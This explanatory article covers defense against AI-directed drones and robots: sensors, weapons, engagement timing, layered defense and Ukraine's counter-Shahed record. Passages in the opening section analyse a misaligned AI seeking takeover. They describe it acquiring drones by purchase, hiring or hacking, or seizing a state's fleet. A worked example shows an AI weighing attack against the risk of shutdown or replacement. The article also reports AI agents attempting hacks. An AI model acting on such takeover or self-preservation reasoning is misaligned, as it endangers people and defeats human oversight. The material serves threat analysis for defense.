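# Physical defense against AI-directed drones and robots

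## What is an AI-directed physical attack, and what would stopping one mean?

In an AI-directed physical attack, software chooses the target, plots the route, or steers a machine into the target, work that a human planner, pilot or gunner would otherwise do. The machine is usually a drone, but it may also be a ground robot. The US Defense Department defines a drone as an aircraft that "does not carry a human operator" and can fly with or without remote control, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). Physical defense means finding the machine, bringing it down, or limiting the damage when it arrives.

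Drones vary in how much their software directs. The Shahed-136, the Iranian drone that first struck Kyiv in October 2022, flew a preprogrammed route, according to the Kyiv Independent, so it used hardly any AI. An FPV ("first-person view") drone is small and cheap, and is used mostly near the front line. A pilot steers it through its camera and depends on a radio link to do so. Terminal guidance reduces that dependence because software on board, often machine vision, steers the last part of the flight without the link. Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine's drones* reports a finding by Kateryna Bondar, who studies the war at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. She found that one or two AI-guided drones per target can often do what otherwise takes eight or nine. On those figures, the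 same stock of drones would reach at least four times as many targets.

AI could also let drones coordinate with one another. "Swarm" here means only drones that coordinate. Journalists often use the word for any large salvo, even if each drone flies a separate preset route.

### Drones and robots by class

The US military sorts drones into five groups by weight, altitude and speed. Group 1 aircraft weigh under 20 pounds (9 kg) and normally stay below 1,200 feet, and Group 2 aircraft weigh up to 55 pounds and fly up to 3,500 feet, according to the trade site C-UAS Hub. Group 3 goes up to 1,320 pounds (600 kg), a range critics consider far too broad. In most American usage, a "small" drone weighs under 55 pounds. According to the Congressional Research Service, however, the military's counter-drone policy extends the term to all of Group 3, so it can cover both a hobby quadcopter and a Shahed.

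The Shahed is the main example of a one-way attack drone, which flies to its target and explodes there. *From Shahed to Geran* (Bondar and Errera, 2026) describes the first version Russia used, renamed Geran, as a delta-winged fiberglass aircraft 11.5 feet (3.5 m) long with a 50-horsepower piston engine and a 118-pound (54 kg) warhead. It weighs around 200 kg, according to *IRGC spox reveals true cost of building Shahed 136 drones*, a report by Iran's Mehr News Agency that draws on CSIS data. CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes* puts the price at $35,000 but notes that estimates vary.

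Russia has since moved to jet engines. Bondar gave the new models' speeds and ranges in NDTV's *600 Km Per Hour Drones Launched In Waves*, along with the price of Ukraine's interceptor drones, which destroy other drones in flight. Fakti.bg's *Russia is rewriting its drone warfare strategy* cites the journalist Ruslan Trad for the jets' price. For FPV drones, *DroneShield-AI* (2026) gives round numbers taken from older work, but it is a preprint about a detection system still in development.

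| Class | Speed | Reach | Price each | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPV drone | about 110 km/h | local | about $500 | *DroneShield-AI* |
| Interceptor drone | 250–300 km/h | local | $1,400–3,000 | NDTV, quoting Bondar |
| Propeller-driven Shahed or Geran-2 | about 180 km/h | 1,000–2,500 km | about $35,000 | Mehr News Agency; price from CSIS |
| Jet-powered Geran-4 and Geran-5 | 300–600 km/h | 450 to almost 1,000 km | $50,000–70,000 | NDTV, quoting Bondar; Fakti.bg |

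A drone's speed limits how long a defender has to respond. If radar first picks up a drone 10 km away, the defender has 200 seconds to identify it, decide and fire if it is a propeller-driven Shahed, and 60 seconds if it is a Geran-5 at full speed. An FPV drone is much slower, but defenders tend to notice it late, and *DroneShield-AI* puts the time available to the operator at three to eight seconds. Altitude affects the choice of weapon. Sandboxx's *Not all drones are created equal* explains that a weapon suited to an FPV drone at 200 feet is the wrong one for a Shahed-type drone at 13,000 feet. Weight also matters, because the Congressional Budget Office's *Options to Counter Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, published in July 2026, leaves everything above Group 3 to traditional antiaircraft weapons. That includes the Geran-5, which weighs 850 kg.

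Ground robots have to cross the terrain that drones fly over. Kallenborn's *Swords and Shields* describes only one combat deployment of a ground robot, Russia's use of the Uran-9, an armed tracked vehicle, in Syria. The Uran-9 struggled to spot enemies more than 1.25 miles away, could not use its sensors or weapons on the move, and lost contact with its operators at shorter distances than its makers had promised. Because it was a single early machine, its failures are poor evidence of what a robot with current software could do.

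### Who sends the machine

A criminal, a terrorist or a small armed group might use AI to plan an attack or to steer drones that nobody in the group could fly well. The Congressional Research Service's *Law Enforcement and the Evolving Counter-Unmanned Aircraft Systems (C-UAS) Landscape* (2026) notes that American police already worry about drones being used for scouting, since they can fly over bollards and checkpoints. Such attackers normally have only a few shop-bought machines, but a group backed by a state can have a state's weapons. The Houthis, an insurgent movement in Yemen, were the first to use the Iranian-designed Shahed drone in combat, against Saudi Arabia in 2019.

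States can mass-produce drones. Trad puts Russian output at about 3,000 jet drones and 2,800 Geran-2s a month, and Bondar and Errera describe a cycle in which Russian engineers redesign their drones within weeks of seeing how they fare against Ukraine's defenses. The United States and China have built their own versions of the Shahed. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends this trend much further, to a scenario in which governments give AI control of fleets of tens of millions of drones and write their red lines into the software, so that a war can escalate before any leader has decided on it. The danger in that scenario comes from the AI following its owners' instructions.

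A misaligned AI pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. The argument for counting it as a possible attacker is that many advanced systems will act toward goals, and one whose goals conflict with human interests may prefer a world in which it is in control (*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, 2025). Such a system starts without a body, so it would have to get hardware somehow.

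The easiest way for an AI to gain control of drones or robots is for people to hand it over. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), expects militaries to build advanced AI into their systems within a few years, because he thinks any country that refused would lose to one that did not. An AI with money and an internet connection could also order drones or parts, or pay people to do it. Or it could break into other people's machines. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that AI agents have already tried to hack government websites and outside companies. Those were attacks on computers, and commanding someone else's drones would take much more.

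These attackers overlap in practice, since a misaligned AI might take over a state's fleet. They differ in numbers, in how much failure they can tolerate, and in whether they can attack the defense's software. These differences determine which defenses are worth having.

### What counts as stopping it

Defenders can stop a drone in flight by disrupting its radio link or navigation (soft kill) or by physically damaging it (hard kill). The interception rate is the share of attacking drones that defenders report shot down or otherwise neutralized, and leakage is the number that get past them. A 90 percent interception rate lets through one drone in an attack of ten and 50 in an attack of 500. Saturation, which means sending more attackers at once than the defense can engage in the time it has, increases leakage further by lowering the interception rate.

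Whether 50 leaks count as failure depends on which of three levels of harm the defense is meant to prevent: the loss of a single target, mass casualties, or people losing control of their society.

The defense of an electrical substation, for example, succeeds if the substation is still standing after the attack, or if engineers have it running again the next day. Hardening covers both, since it includes walls and nets as well as spare parts and fast repair. Point defense, which protects one site at short range, also suits this job. The Congressional Budget Office worked out a layered point defense for a five-by-five-mile military base, with radars, jammers, interceptors and handheld devices, and warned that a large enough attack could still overwhelm it.

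Preventing mass casualties, unlike protecting a single site, requires area defense, because an attacker who finds a substation well guarded can send drones to a market square instead. The defense has to be judged by how many drones get through across a whole city or country. CSIS's *Drone Saturation* similarly concludes that in war, defenses around airfields and mobile counter-drone units will not be enough when the attacker uses masses of drones to wear down air defenses and open a path for more advanced weapons.

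The number of drones shot down may hardly affect whether a society loses control over its own affairs. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses the Chilean coup of 1973 as its analogy. A covert conspiracy quickly took over an established state, and 17 years of dictatorship followed, with thousands reportedly killed and tens of thousands reportedly tortured. Humans did all of this, and the analogy shows only that a small group acting in secret can take over a state quickly. But the plotters commanded the Chilean army, so they didn't need to defeat it. An AI that already ran a country's drones would be in a similar position.

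So a defense can work at one level and fail at another. Ukraine loses buildings and power equipment to Russian drones, but its government still functions. A country could also protect every substation and still lose its government to a conspiracy that didn't attack any of them.

Deterrence further reduces how well a defense must work. Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that a high probability of an attack failing even partially would strongly deter an AI that already holds a powerful position. He was replying to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a misaligned AI kills nearly everyone.

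An AI deciding whether to attack would compare the expected value of attacking with the value of its present position. Suppose, for illustration, that it rates its present position at 90, complete victory at 100, and a failed attack, which leads to discovery and shutdown, at 0. Attacking is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 90 percent. A defense that cuts the chance to 80 percent therefore prevents the attack, even though it would fail to stop four out of five attempts. But an AI that expected its developers to replace it soon might rate its present position at only 20, and then any chance above 20 percent would make the attack worthwhile.

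This kind of deterrence works only on attackers with something to lose. According to CSIS, fewer than one in ten Shahed drones hits its target, but Russia still fires mass salvos almost daily. Each failure costs it about $35,000, and the drones that get through and the fear the salvos cause are worth more than that to Russia. CSIS calls the Shahed the most cost-effective munition in Russia's strike arsenal. A terrorist who expects to die in the attack has even less reason to stop.

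### The offense-defense balance

The offense-defense balance is how much an attacker must invest to succeed against a given investment in defense. If a defender spends $1 million guarding a power station and an attacker can still wreck it for $100,000, offense has the advantage. If wrecking it takes $10 million, defense has the advantage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that harms become less likely and less severe when the balance shifts toward defense. A shift toward offense has the opposite effect.

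The cost-exchange ratio is a narrower measure. It is what the defender spends to stop one attacker, divided by what that attacker cost. One interceptor drone at $1,400 to $3,000 against one Shahed at $35,000 gives a ratio between 0.04 and 0.09, which is very good for the defender, though it leaves out the cost of misses, crews and radars. The same interceptor cannot catch the Gerans that Russia has fitted with jet engines, which fly at 500 km/h. Against those, Ukraine has to fall back on scarce and expensive missiles, Bondar told NDTV, and the ratio turns against Ukraine.

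People have a poor record of predicting shifts in the balance between offense and defense. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance*, note that most analysts before the First World War failed to see how far machine guns and barbed wire had tilted the balance toward defense. They think new kinds of weapons are especially hard to judge in advance, because both sides learn how to use them by trial and error. The effect of adding more of an existing weapon is easier to analyze, and they model what happens as swarms grow.

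There are arguments that AI favors attackers and arguments that it favors defenders. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (Corsi, Kilian and Mallah, 2024) treats society as a whole as the defender and argues that attackers often start ahead, since exploiting one weakness takes less coordination than covering them all. Kallenborn suggests autonomous weapons might favor the defender. A defensive weapon can stay in one place and watch ground its owner knows, so it should cost less, and the defender can arrange that ground to confuse the attacker's sensors. The cost argument is sound for a mine or a gun beside a runway, but weaker for an interceptor, which has to chase something that may be faster.

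### Why AI safety writers care, and what drones leave out

Most technical work on AI safety tries to make the AI itself trustworthy. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) describes a dilemma in that approach. If advanced AI is misaligned, it may take power from humanity. If it is aligned, meaning it does what the people in charge of it want, those people gain an unparalleled concentration of power and could use it to take control. Physical defense is attractive because it avoids this dilemma. A net over a substation stops a drone whether a criminal, a general or a misaligned AI launched it, and people can hang the net without solving alignment first.

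Vitalik Buterin advocates a program he calls defensive acceleration, which means speeding up technologies that protect people, including better fortifications and more resilient infrastructure (Wiblin and Harris 2024, *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI*). He later summed up his preference as "armor the sheep" over "hunt down all the wolves". Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, replied that armor is sometimes not feasible, and that societies deal with murder by catching murderers because they cannot put everyone in body armor.

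A defense against one drone works no matter who sent it. This is less true against ten thousand drones, and not true if the attacker can switch off the radar. A criminal with a few quadcopters can't attack at that scale or switch off the radar.

Drone defenses also do nothing against attacks that use no drones or robots. In *AI 2027* the AI kills most people with biological weapons and uses drones only to hunt down the survivors. Buterin proposes defending against the biological weapons with air filtering, ultraviolet lamps and rapid detection of new viruses. He also says his argument holds only if the AI can't hack every country's defenses at once and doesn't control information so thoroughly that people see no reason to defend themselves.

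## How does a counter-drone system find and stop a drone?

A counter-drone system must complete six steps, which soldiers call the kill chain, before a drone reaches its target. It detects something in the air, tracks it long enough to determine where it is heading, and identifies it as a hostile drone rather than a bird or a hobbyist's quadcopter. Then a person or a program decides whether to engage it and with which weapon, the weapon engages, and the crew confirms that the drone is down or tries again.

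Good weapons don't help if an earlier step fails. In January 2024 an Iranian-made Shahed-101 hit a housing unit on the border between Jordan and Syria, killing three American soldiers and injuring 40. The Washington Times (2025) reported that US forces had detected the drone long before it struck but dismissed it as "possibly birds or trash" and did not investigate. Interception can also fail. *Countering the Swarm* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes an attack by two drones on al-Asad Airbase in Iraq on October 17, 2023. US forces shot down one and damaged the other, which kept flying and injured several troops. A false alarm at the same base that day led to the death of a civilian contractor, who had a heart attack.

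### How the sensors work

A radar sends out radio energy and measures the echo. The Congressional Budget Office conservatively estimates that radar can detect small drones from about 6 miles (10 km) away, the longest range of any sensor it considered. The echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, because the signal spreads out on the way to the drone and the echo spreads out on the way back. So a drone that reflects a hundredth as much energy as a light aircraft has to come within about a third of the distance before the same radar detects it.

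Drones are even harder to detect when they fly low and slowly. Radar needs a clear line to the drone, and trees and buildings block that line, so crews may have to put the radar on a rooftop or raised platform. Many air-defense radars also filter out slow-moving echoes because most come from the ground, so they miss hovering drones. Radars made for small drones keep the slow echoes and use software to tell drones from birds, according to the Center for the Study of the Drone's *Counter-Drone Systems* (2019).

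The software can identify a drone partly by its rotors. An object moving toward a radar slightly raises the frequency of the echo, and spinning blades add a rapid flutter, called the micro-Doppler signature, even when the drone hovers. *Securing the Skies* (2025), a survey of drone detection research, cites a radar method that located drones to within decimeters ten times a second. It also warns that clutter and interference can degrade radar, particularly in cities.

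Radio detectors scan for the signals between a drone and its pilot. They can detect a drone up to about 2.5 miles (4 km) away and still work, though less well, when something blocks the direct line to it. Radio stations and other transmitters shorten that range. A drone that follows a preset route or is controlled through a fiber-optic cable emits no radio control signal. *Vision-Based Anti Unmanned Aerial Technology* (2025), another research survey, attributes the high false-alarm rates of early single-sensor systems to overlapping radio bands, the weak echoes of small drones and the need for the drone to transmit.

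Cameras are the best sensors for identifying objects. In good light they detect small drones up to about 2 miles (3.2 km) away. Thermal cameras, which pick up the drone's own heat, have a range of about 1.3 miles (2.1 km) and work only when the drone is clearly warmer or colder than its background. Rain, fog and smoke make both less effective.

The main difficulty in finding a drone with a camera is pointing the camera in the right direction. At 3.2 km, a drone 30 cm across spans about 0.005 degrees. If a camera covers a 60-degree slice of sky with 4,000 pixels across, each pixel covers 0.015 degrees, so the drone fills about a third of a pixel. If the camera zooms in to a one-degree slice, the drone spans about 20 pixels, enough to start telling it from a bird, but the view is only a sixtieth as wide. A radar or radio detector therefore usually finds the object first and steers the camera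 to it.

Microphones pick up the noise of motors and propellers. They are cheap and give off no signal, but traffic or gunfire can interfere with them, and crews have to retrain the network if they move it. The noise of a drone 3 km away takes almost nine seconds to arrive. In that time a Shahed flying at 180 km/h moves about 440 meters, and a jet-powered Geran at 600 km/h moves almost 1.5 km, so a single microphone is a poor way to aim a gun. A long chain of microphones can still follow a drone across a country, and CSIS reports that Ukraine has tens of thousands of them.

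Fog, noise and radio interference each affect some sensors but not others, so designers combine several types. *Radar and Acoustic Sensor Fusion using a Transformer Encoder* (2025) describes a neural network trained on radar and raw sound together, and reports better detection and classification than from a single sensor. Ukraine's DELTA software does something similar on a national scale, combining drone tracks with radar coverage and the radio frequencies in use. Commanders use it to choose between guns, jammers and aircraft.

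### Ways of stopping the drone

The ranges below come from the Congressional Budget Office, except those for guns and microwaves, which are typical values, and those for lasers, which come from Freedom Bunker's *Ukrainian Laser Downs Russian Jet Drone In 'World First'* (2026). That article compares Ukraine's small Blysk laser with Israel's much larger Iron Beam.

| Method | Range | Drones at one time | Main limits |
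|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed jammer | 1–2 miles (1.6–3.2 km) | one, or all on the frequencies it covers | only works on drones that use a radio link |
| Handheld jammer | 550 yards (500 m) | one | the operator must keep it pointed at the drone |
| Guns | about 1 km (machine gun) to 4 km (cannon) | one | ammunition; stray rounds fall back to earth |
| Missiles and interceptor drones | about 6 miles (10 km) | one per interceptor | stocks; falling debris |
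| Laser | up to 1 km (Blysk) or 10 km (Iron Beam) | one | cloud and fog; time on target |
| High-power microwave | a few kilometers | many | can damage friendly electronics |
| Launched net | 300 feet (90 m) | one, usually | the drone may already be close enough to attack |

**Jamming and false signals.** A jammer can drown out the control link with noise or send the drone false commands. The drone then typically flies home, goes to another preset point, or hovers. Noise across a whole band affects every drone using that band. A jammer that attacks one drone's channel disturbs less of the surrounding radio traffic, but it has to stay on that drone until the drone is out of action, and it can't engage drones on other frequencies in the meantime. Either way, the drone takes time to react, so a scouting drone may still get its pictures.

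Jamming can also target navigation. Satellite signals are very faint when they reach a drone, so a modest transmitter can cover them with noise, or imitate them and make the drone miscalculate its position. According to CSIS, Ukraine relied increasingly on electronic warfare to make Shaheds less accurate, because there were too many to intercept one by one. A Shahed that has lost its way still comes down somewhere with its warhead, which is acceptable over farmland but much less so over a city. Jamming has since lost much of its effect because of drones that fly without a radio link or steer themselves at the end of their flight.

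**Guns.** A cannon shell takes roughly a second to travel a kilometer. In that second a Shahed flies 50 meters, about 14 times its own length, and a jet-powered Geran can fly over 160, so the gunner has to aim ahead of the drone. In an automated turret, a radar or camera measures the drone's position many times a second, a computer works out where it will be when the shell arrives, and motors point the gun. A proximity fuze sets off the shell when it passes near the drone, which makes up for part of the remaining error.

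Ukraine's General Staff lists several cannon systems among its short-range defenses, as well as mobile teams with machine guns and shoulder-fired missiles. These teams have shot down jet-powered drones, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine intercepting more Russian Geran-4 jet-powered drones, General Staff says*. The General Staff's interception rate of nearly 60 percent against the Geran-4 covers every weapon from machine guns to F-16s and does not include a separate rate for guns.

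**Rockets and missiles.** Manufacturers designed most antiaircraft missiles to hit piloted aircraft up to about 9 miles (14 km) away, and only recently made smaller, cheaper ones that can follow a small drone. Guided rockets are a middle option, such as the American Advanced Precision Kill Weapon System, which adds a guidance kit to an ordinary rocket. The rocket flies toward a laser spot that someone has to hold on the drone until impact. CNAS recommends buying large stockpiles of such rockets, but supply is already a problem. In June 2025 the United States diverted a shipment of counter-drone rockets meant for Ukraine to its own forces in the Middle East.

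**Interceptor drones** ram the attacker or explode beside it. They can wait in the air above a site, and a crew can redirect one after launch. Ukraine is testing new models, and its military says some have shot down dozens of jet-powered Gerans. An interceptor that carries no explosives is less dangerous to people below than a missile, but the wreckage still falls, possibly with the attacker's warhead. For that reason, the Congressional Budget Office expects policy to limit how far out American bases could use them.

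**Lasers.** A laser heats one spot on the drone until the skin burns through or the parts inside fail. The speed depends on how tightly the beam is focused as well as on its power, the laser specialist Oleksii Kahliak explained in Fakti.bg's *What Ukraine’s New Laser Weapons Can Do* (2026). Even a perfect beam spreads with distance. If the range doubles, the spot covers four times the area and each point heats a quarter as fast. With the same optics and clear air, a 100-kilowatt laser (about Iron Beam's power) at 5 km heats its target about as fast as a 4-kilowatt laser (Blysk's power) at 1 km.

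On November 25, 2026, Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, announced that the Blysk laser had shot down a jet-powered Geran drone, which he called a world first. Nobody has independently verified this, according to Birchall (2026), in *Kyiv*, and the Russian government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta claims that the Geran destroyed the laser instead. *Ukraine says laser downs Russian drone for first time* (The Times of Israel, 2026) reports that Brave1, the Ukrainian state-backed defense group that funded the laser's developer, told AFP that laser air defense "remains an experimental technology". The US military makes a more modest claim, that an Army laser brought down three drones linked to drug cartels in Texas on the night of August 25–26, 2026. Neither event involved a large attack.

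Estimates of how long the beam must stay on target range from seconds, according to Carmine Sky, which makes Blysk, to tens of seconds, according to the Congressional Budget Office. A Geran flying at 400 km/h takes at most 18 seconds to cross the area within a laser's 1 km range. If the shootdown happened as Ukraine describes and the published range and speed are right, the burn took less than 18 seconds, which fits the company's estimate better. But if a drone flies straight at the laser at 600 km/h, the crew has only six seconds to stop it.

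Bad weather is a laser's most obvious weakness because cloud and fog scatter the beam. Carmine Sky said Kyiv's weather kept Blysk from engaging anything in its first days on duty. The equipment is also delicate. In Defense News' *Army readies to launch 2026 competition for counter-drone laser weapon* (2025), Colonel Adam Miller, who ran the US Army's directed-energy programs, listed the optics among the parts that fail most often.

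A laser beam that misses its target keeps going, and it can blind a person or damage a satellite. Army Times' *5 US bases selected for anti-drone pilot program* (2026) reports that aviation regulators suddenly closed the airspace over El Paso, Texas, twice in February 2026, after the Pentagon let border officers use anti-drone lasers. The Pentagon and the regulators tested the lasers together in March and announced in April that a safety assessment had found no risk to passenger aircraft.

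**Microwaves.** A high-power microwave weapon overloads drones' electronics with a wide beam, so a single burst can stop many drones, while a laser has to burn through them one at a time (Military Times, *Pentagon names 4 directed-energy weapons for counter-drone program at US bases*, 2026). The wide beam can also damage friendly electronics nearby. It weakens quickly with distance, so microwaves are a last line of defense. CNAS calls them the technology most capable of defeating swarms, but there is little public evidence from combat. In October 2026, the Pentagon chose one microwave system and three lasers for a year-long trial at American bases, partly to find out how they perform and what they cost to run.

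Test results may overstate how well counter-drone systems work. AeroVironment says its LOCUST laser tracked and defeated target drones from the deck of an aircraft carrier in October 2025, but the company is describing its own product. CNAS found that the Pentagon often tests counter-drone prototypes against unrealistic copies of enemy drones, which creates false confidence.

**Nets.** A person or another drone can launch a net that tangles the attacking drone's rotors, so it falls close to where it was caught. Few methods are safer for bystanders. But a net launcher with a range of 90 meters gets only one chance at an FPV drone flying at 110 km/h, which covers that distance in three seconds.

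### How many shots fit in the time

The time a defender has is

time to engage = (detection distance − distance at which the drone must be stopped) / speed.

If a radar detects a drone at 6 miles (9.7 km), the Congressional Budget Office's figure, and the defender has to stop it at least 1 km out, the drone has 8.7 km to fly before that point. The times assumed here for illustration are 30 seconds in total for tracking, identifying and deciding, and 20 seconds for each engagement, including the time to see whether it worked. The jet speeds are the range Freedom Bunker gives, and CSIS puts one jet model, the Geran-3, at 550 to 600 km/h.

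| Drone | Speed | Time available | Complete engagements, one weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPV drone | 110 km/h | 283 seconds | 12 |
| Propeller-driven Shahed | 180 km/h | 173 seconds | 7 |
| Jet-powered Geran, slower end | 400 km/h | 78 seconds | 2 |
| Jet-powered Geran, faster end | 600 km/h | 52 seconds | 1 |

The fastest Geran, a jet, flies a little over three times as fast as the Shahed, but the defender gets only a seventh as many shots at it. Preparation takes 30 seconds against either drone, which is more than half of the available time against the jet. The figure for FPV drones is too high, because defenders often notice them only in the last few seconds.

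Detection distance matters just as much. A site with only cameras, which have a range of 3.2 km, gets 44 seconds against a propeller-driven Shahed. Preparation takes 30 of those seconds, which leaves too little time for one complete engagement. Each extra kilometer of warning adds 20 seconds against the Shahed and six against the fastest jet. A national network of microphones is therefore useful even if each one is imprecise. A warning about a Shahed 100 km away gives a crew 33 minutes to get ready, and a warning about a jet flying at 600 km/h from the same distance gives them ten.

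Early warning doesn't extend the weapon's range, however. Suppose an interceptor drone flies at 300 km/h and takes off from the defended site 30 seconds after the radar detects the attacker. It meets a Shahed head-on about 5 km out, and if it misses, it can turn around and catch up. It meets a Geran flying at 600 km/h only about 1.5 km out, and if it misses, it can't catch up because the Geran is twice as fast. These figures leave out the time the interceptor needs to climb and accelerate, so the real distances are shorter. The crew needs either a faster interceptor or one launched earlier and already waiting in the air.

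### What software does and what people approve

By the same calculation, automating the decision helps most against the fastest drones. If software cuts the 30 seconds of preparation to 10, the defender gets two shots at the fastest Geran instead of one, and eight at the Shahed instead of seven.

Software already does much of the tracking and aiming. It can also recognize drones in camera images and compare data from different sensors. When several drones arrive together, it can suggest which weapon should target which drone. The Congressional Budget Office includes a command system of this kind in each of its layered options. *World War I was the crucible of air power* (2024), a paper by Jack Watling and Justin Bronk for the British defense institute RUSI, lists in its summary software that identifies and ranks threats as something a future force will need.

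Lieutenant General Joseph Jarrard, a senior officer at NORAD, the command that guards North American airspace, said in August 2026 that it lacks both the sensors and the decision speed to deal with swarms of small drones. "We're not there yet," he said (Athrappully, 2026, *War Department Expands Use Of High-Energy Laser And Microwave Capabilities*).

The operator of a counter-drone system can confirm each shot, or watch the system fire by itself and stop it when something looks wrong. Pentagon policy, quoted in *Countering Swarms* (Bell, 2022), calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". By that definition, a turret aimed entirely by computer is autonomous if a soldier only switches it on, but not if the soldier has to approve each target.

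Human approval matters most when friendly aircraft share the sky. A gun that fires at everything small and fast inside a closed zone might be acceptable around an ammunition dump in a war, but not beside an airport. The Congressional Budget Office says detection ranges must exceed weapon ranges so that commanders have time to assess the threat. But a person who needs five seconds to approve each shot would need over four minutes for 50 drones. Against an attack of that size, people can realistically approve only the rules in advance, such as where and when the system may fire.

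Faster software doesn't fix bad identification, either. If the program labels a drone as a bird, it will repeat the mistake of January 2024 in less time. If it raises too many false alarms, the crew will learn to ignore it.

### Why defenders use layers

The Congressional Budget Office compared several combinations of equipment for its model military base, assuming ideal conditions for each. Twelve systems that detect and jam radio links would protect about 100 square miles, while four radars with four interceptor launchers would protect 557. Combining all of this equipment with handheld jammers would cover no more ground than the radars and interceptors alone, but it could engage more drones at once and would give the crew another defense against drones that got past the interceptors.

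Adding layers of defense reduces the number of drones that get through, but only among those the sensors detect. Suppose a site has three layers, each of which stops 70 percent of the drones that reach it. If their failures are unrelated, 2.7 percent of detected drones get through all three (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). If the sensors miss one drone in ten, the share of all drones that get through rises to 12.4 percent, and adding weapons cannot bring it below 10 percent. Better sensors would then help more than a fourth weapon.

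Parts of a counter-drone system often fail for the same reason. Fog weakens both cameras and lasers. A drone without a radio link evades both the radio detector and the jammer, because both depend on that link. In fog, a second laser would add almost nothing, but a gun aimed by radar could still fire.

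## How did Ukraine's defense keep pace with Russia's long-range drones?

Ukraine built its layered defense during the war, mostly in response to changes in Russia's drones. By its own count, it stopped about 94 percent of them in May 2026 and about 87 percent in November, after Russia had switched much of its production to jet-powered models. Russia launched about a quarter fewer drones in November than in May, but about 60 percent more got through.

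Defence24's *Race for the skies* (2026) reports that Russia launched about 2,800 long-range drones in 2023, or 230 a month, and more than 41,500 in the first seven months of 2026, or 5,900 a month. Russian factories built about 5,800 drones a month by 2026, twice as many as in the whole of 2023. The article gives the same figure, 2,800, for launches and production in 2023, which is suspicious because Russia had also imported finished drones from Iran.

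### Guns, jamming and mass launches

Russia began importing Shaheds in 2022 and soon set up its own production line at Yelabuga in Tatarstan, according to the Kyiv Independent's *As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech* (2026). Antiaircraft missiles could shoot Shaheds down, but Ukraine had too few, and each cost many times more than its target.

Mobile crews with machine guns were a cheaper defense. In May 2025, the Kyiv Independent's *How Russia's Shahed drones are getting more dangerous* described a crew that had guarded the northwestern side of Kyiv for two years. Its commander, Oleksiy, said the crew had five or six seconds to find, aim at and destroy a low-flying drone. Jamming added another cheap layer of defense by pushing drones off course.

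CSIS found that Russia's average weekly drone launches rose from about 130 to a peak of about 1,100 within six months from September 2024, and that the number of drones hitting something each week rose almost tenfold, to about 110. The share that hit therefore hardly changed, from about 9 percent before the increase to 10 percent at the peak. Ukraine's defense was working about as well as before against more than eight times as many drones.

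Ukraine's defense started to work less well in the spring of 2025. Using Ukrainian Air Force reports, the Kyiv Independent counted 111 drones that got through in February, 404 in March and 424 in April, even though Russia launched about a third fewer drones in April than in March. The newspaper attributed this mainly to new jet engines, which let some drones fly faster and above the reach of machine guns. Jet engines can't be the whole explanation, because Russia did not launch jet-powered drones in large numbers until the summer of 2026.

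Ukraine's interception rate reached its low point in October 2025. Ukraine stopped 4,242 of 5,312 drones, just under 80 percent, compared with over 90 percent at the start of the year, according to an ABC News analysis reported by Espreso (2025). CSIS's *Russia’s Intense Air Campaign in October* (2025) likewise estimated that 15 to 20 percent of Shaheds hit their targets, and found that launches had leveled off at about 5,000 a month since May. Rising numbers therefore no longer explained the drop in Ukraine's rate. CSIS thought Russia had become better at coordinating its attacks.

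### Interceptor drones

In 2024, Ukrainian soldiers began using modified FPV drones to hunt slow reconnaissance drones. That April, Brave1, the state-backed defense group, opened a competition for purpose-built interceptors that could engage targets flying at up to 150 km/h. This was fast enough for reconnaissance drones but not for a Shahed flying at 180 km/h.

Faster interceptors arrived within about a year. In June 2025, officials in the Kyiv region reported that one unit, Clear Sky, had destroyed 33 Russian drones with interceptors in a single night, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *A new recipe against Russian Shahed drones* (2025).

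A radar team spots the Shahed and directs a crew to launch an interceptor. The operator then finds the target through the interceptor's camera and catches up with it from behind. In *Russia's faster Shaheds could rival ballistic missiles this winter*, Moskalenko (2026), an analyst at a foundation that supplies interceptor crews, Come Back Alive, explains that an interceptor needed to be only about 30 km/h faster than the old Shaheds to do this efficiently. He calls weather the system's one clear weakness, since operators have trouble finding drones in fog or low cloud. Air Force spokesman Yurii Ihnat has pointed out that fog also causes problems for the Russians.

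Ukraine built 100,000 interceptors in 2025, according to its National Security and Defense Council. Military Times, citing the air force and commander-in-chief Oleksandr Syrskyi, reported that by early 2026 interceptors accounted for one in three Russian aerial targets destroyed over the country, and more than 70 percent of the Shaheds brought down over Kyiv in February.

How often interceptors succeed is unclear. President Zelensky gave an average success rate above 60 percent, but Syrskyi said interceptors flew about 6,300 sorties in February and destroyed more than 1,500 drones, or about one for every four flights. Both figures could be right if many interceptors never reached a target and Zelensky counted only those that did.

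Defence24 reports that Ukraine intercepted more than 33,000 drones in March 2026. Most of these must have been reconnaissance and short-range drones near the front, because Russia's record for long-range launches in a single month is about 8,000.

Ukraine's interception rate against Russia's long-range drones peaked at around 95 percent in the spring of 2026. During the war in the Persian Gulf, after Iranian drones had penetrated the defenses of U.S. bases, the United States brought in Ukrainian interceptors and specialists to help protect them.

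### The switch to jets

Oleksiy's crew recorded a Shahed flying at 477 km/h in March 2025. Jet-powered drones were still uncommon on June 4, 2026, when Syrskyi warned that Russia planned to raise their share of its strike drones to half. Ihnat told the Kyiv Independent that Russia launched five times as many jets in July as in June. In August it launched nearly 800 in four days. By then, according to Ukraine's military intelligence, Russia was producing more jets than propeller-driven Geran-2s.

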